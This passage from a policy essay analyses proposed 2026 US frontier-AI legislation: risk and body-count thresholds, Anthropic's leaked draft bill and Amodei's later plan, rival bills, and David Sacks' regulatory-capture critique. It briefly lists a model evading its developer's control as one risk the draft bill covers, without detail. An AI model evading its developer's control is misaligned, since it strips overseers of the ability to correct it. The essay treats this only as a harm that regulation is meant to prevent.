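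The argument for delay is much stronger for the test score in a cut-off than for the acceptable risk behind it. Which score on which test corresponds to a dangerous model may change every few months, and a regulator should be able to update it without a new law. The number of deaths considered tolerable changes more slowly. Britain's 1 in 10,000 limit for the public, for example, has outlasted several generations of the equipment it applies to. A government could therefore fix the acceptable risk early and attach an expiry date to each test score derived from it.

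### The argument over government authority in 2026

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the release of frontier models to be "blocked or reversed" if they didn't meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after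 completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that safety advocates were furious and complained that the draft let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. That complaint seems misplaced, because any limit on risk implies a body count, and it is better to state that number openly. The better objection is that the draft gave a severity without a probability. HSE's 2001 guidance uses nearly the same severity, an accident that kills 50 or more people, but it calls the risk intolerable if the accident is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. Instead of a probability, the draft uses the word "imminent". A model with a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people would be far over the British limit, but a company's lawyers could argue that the risk was not imminent.

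Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft AI bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible. Within days, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

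Amodei went much further on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause but outlines a law that would hand the government several decisions that companies now make for themselves:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
- Federal agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test frontier models and could block a training run as well as a release.
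- An agency would stop models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in words that Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, quotes.
- A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the combination close to a license to train, since the agency could act without an imminent risk. According to Parekh, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, but came to prefer capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't block models arbitrarily or in secret. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,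 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that federal law would be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to set stricter limits in most areas.

The agency would then have the hard task of putting a number on "corresponding", another term that lacks one. An official would have to decide how much extra security a given increase in hacking skill requires, though that official would at least own no shares in the company.

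OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar call hours later, also proposing that developers prove their safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Parekh notes that they gave the government no role. A bill from Democrats Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders would go to the other extreme. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that it would let the head of a new federal department define "advanced" AI and move the threshold as the technology changed. That would keep the numbers from going out of date, but one appointee would answer both the factual question and the value question, and could change the answers at will.

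David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. He argued that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies with many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A $10 million assessment is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $50 million.

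Sacks has good grounds for objecting to the compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October draft treated any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier model. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks puts the leading models at around 10<sup>27</sup>, so the threshold is about 100 times too low to cover only those models. A higher threshold would fix this, but like any compute threshold it would miss some small, dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry particularly about the ones that anyone can download and modify.

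The charge is less convincing against the plan as a whole. Capability thresholds would most burden the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, while a startup whose model can't do anything dangerous would mostly pay for the tests that show it. Sacks could reply that the tests are the fixed cost he was complaining about, and that a company that helps design them will find them easier to pass. Those are good reasons to keep Anthropic from drafting the thresholds, but not to leave them where they are now, in documents that each company writes for itself and can change whenever it likes.
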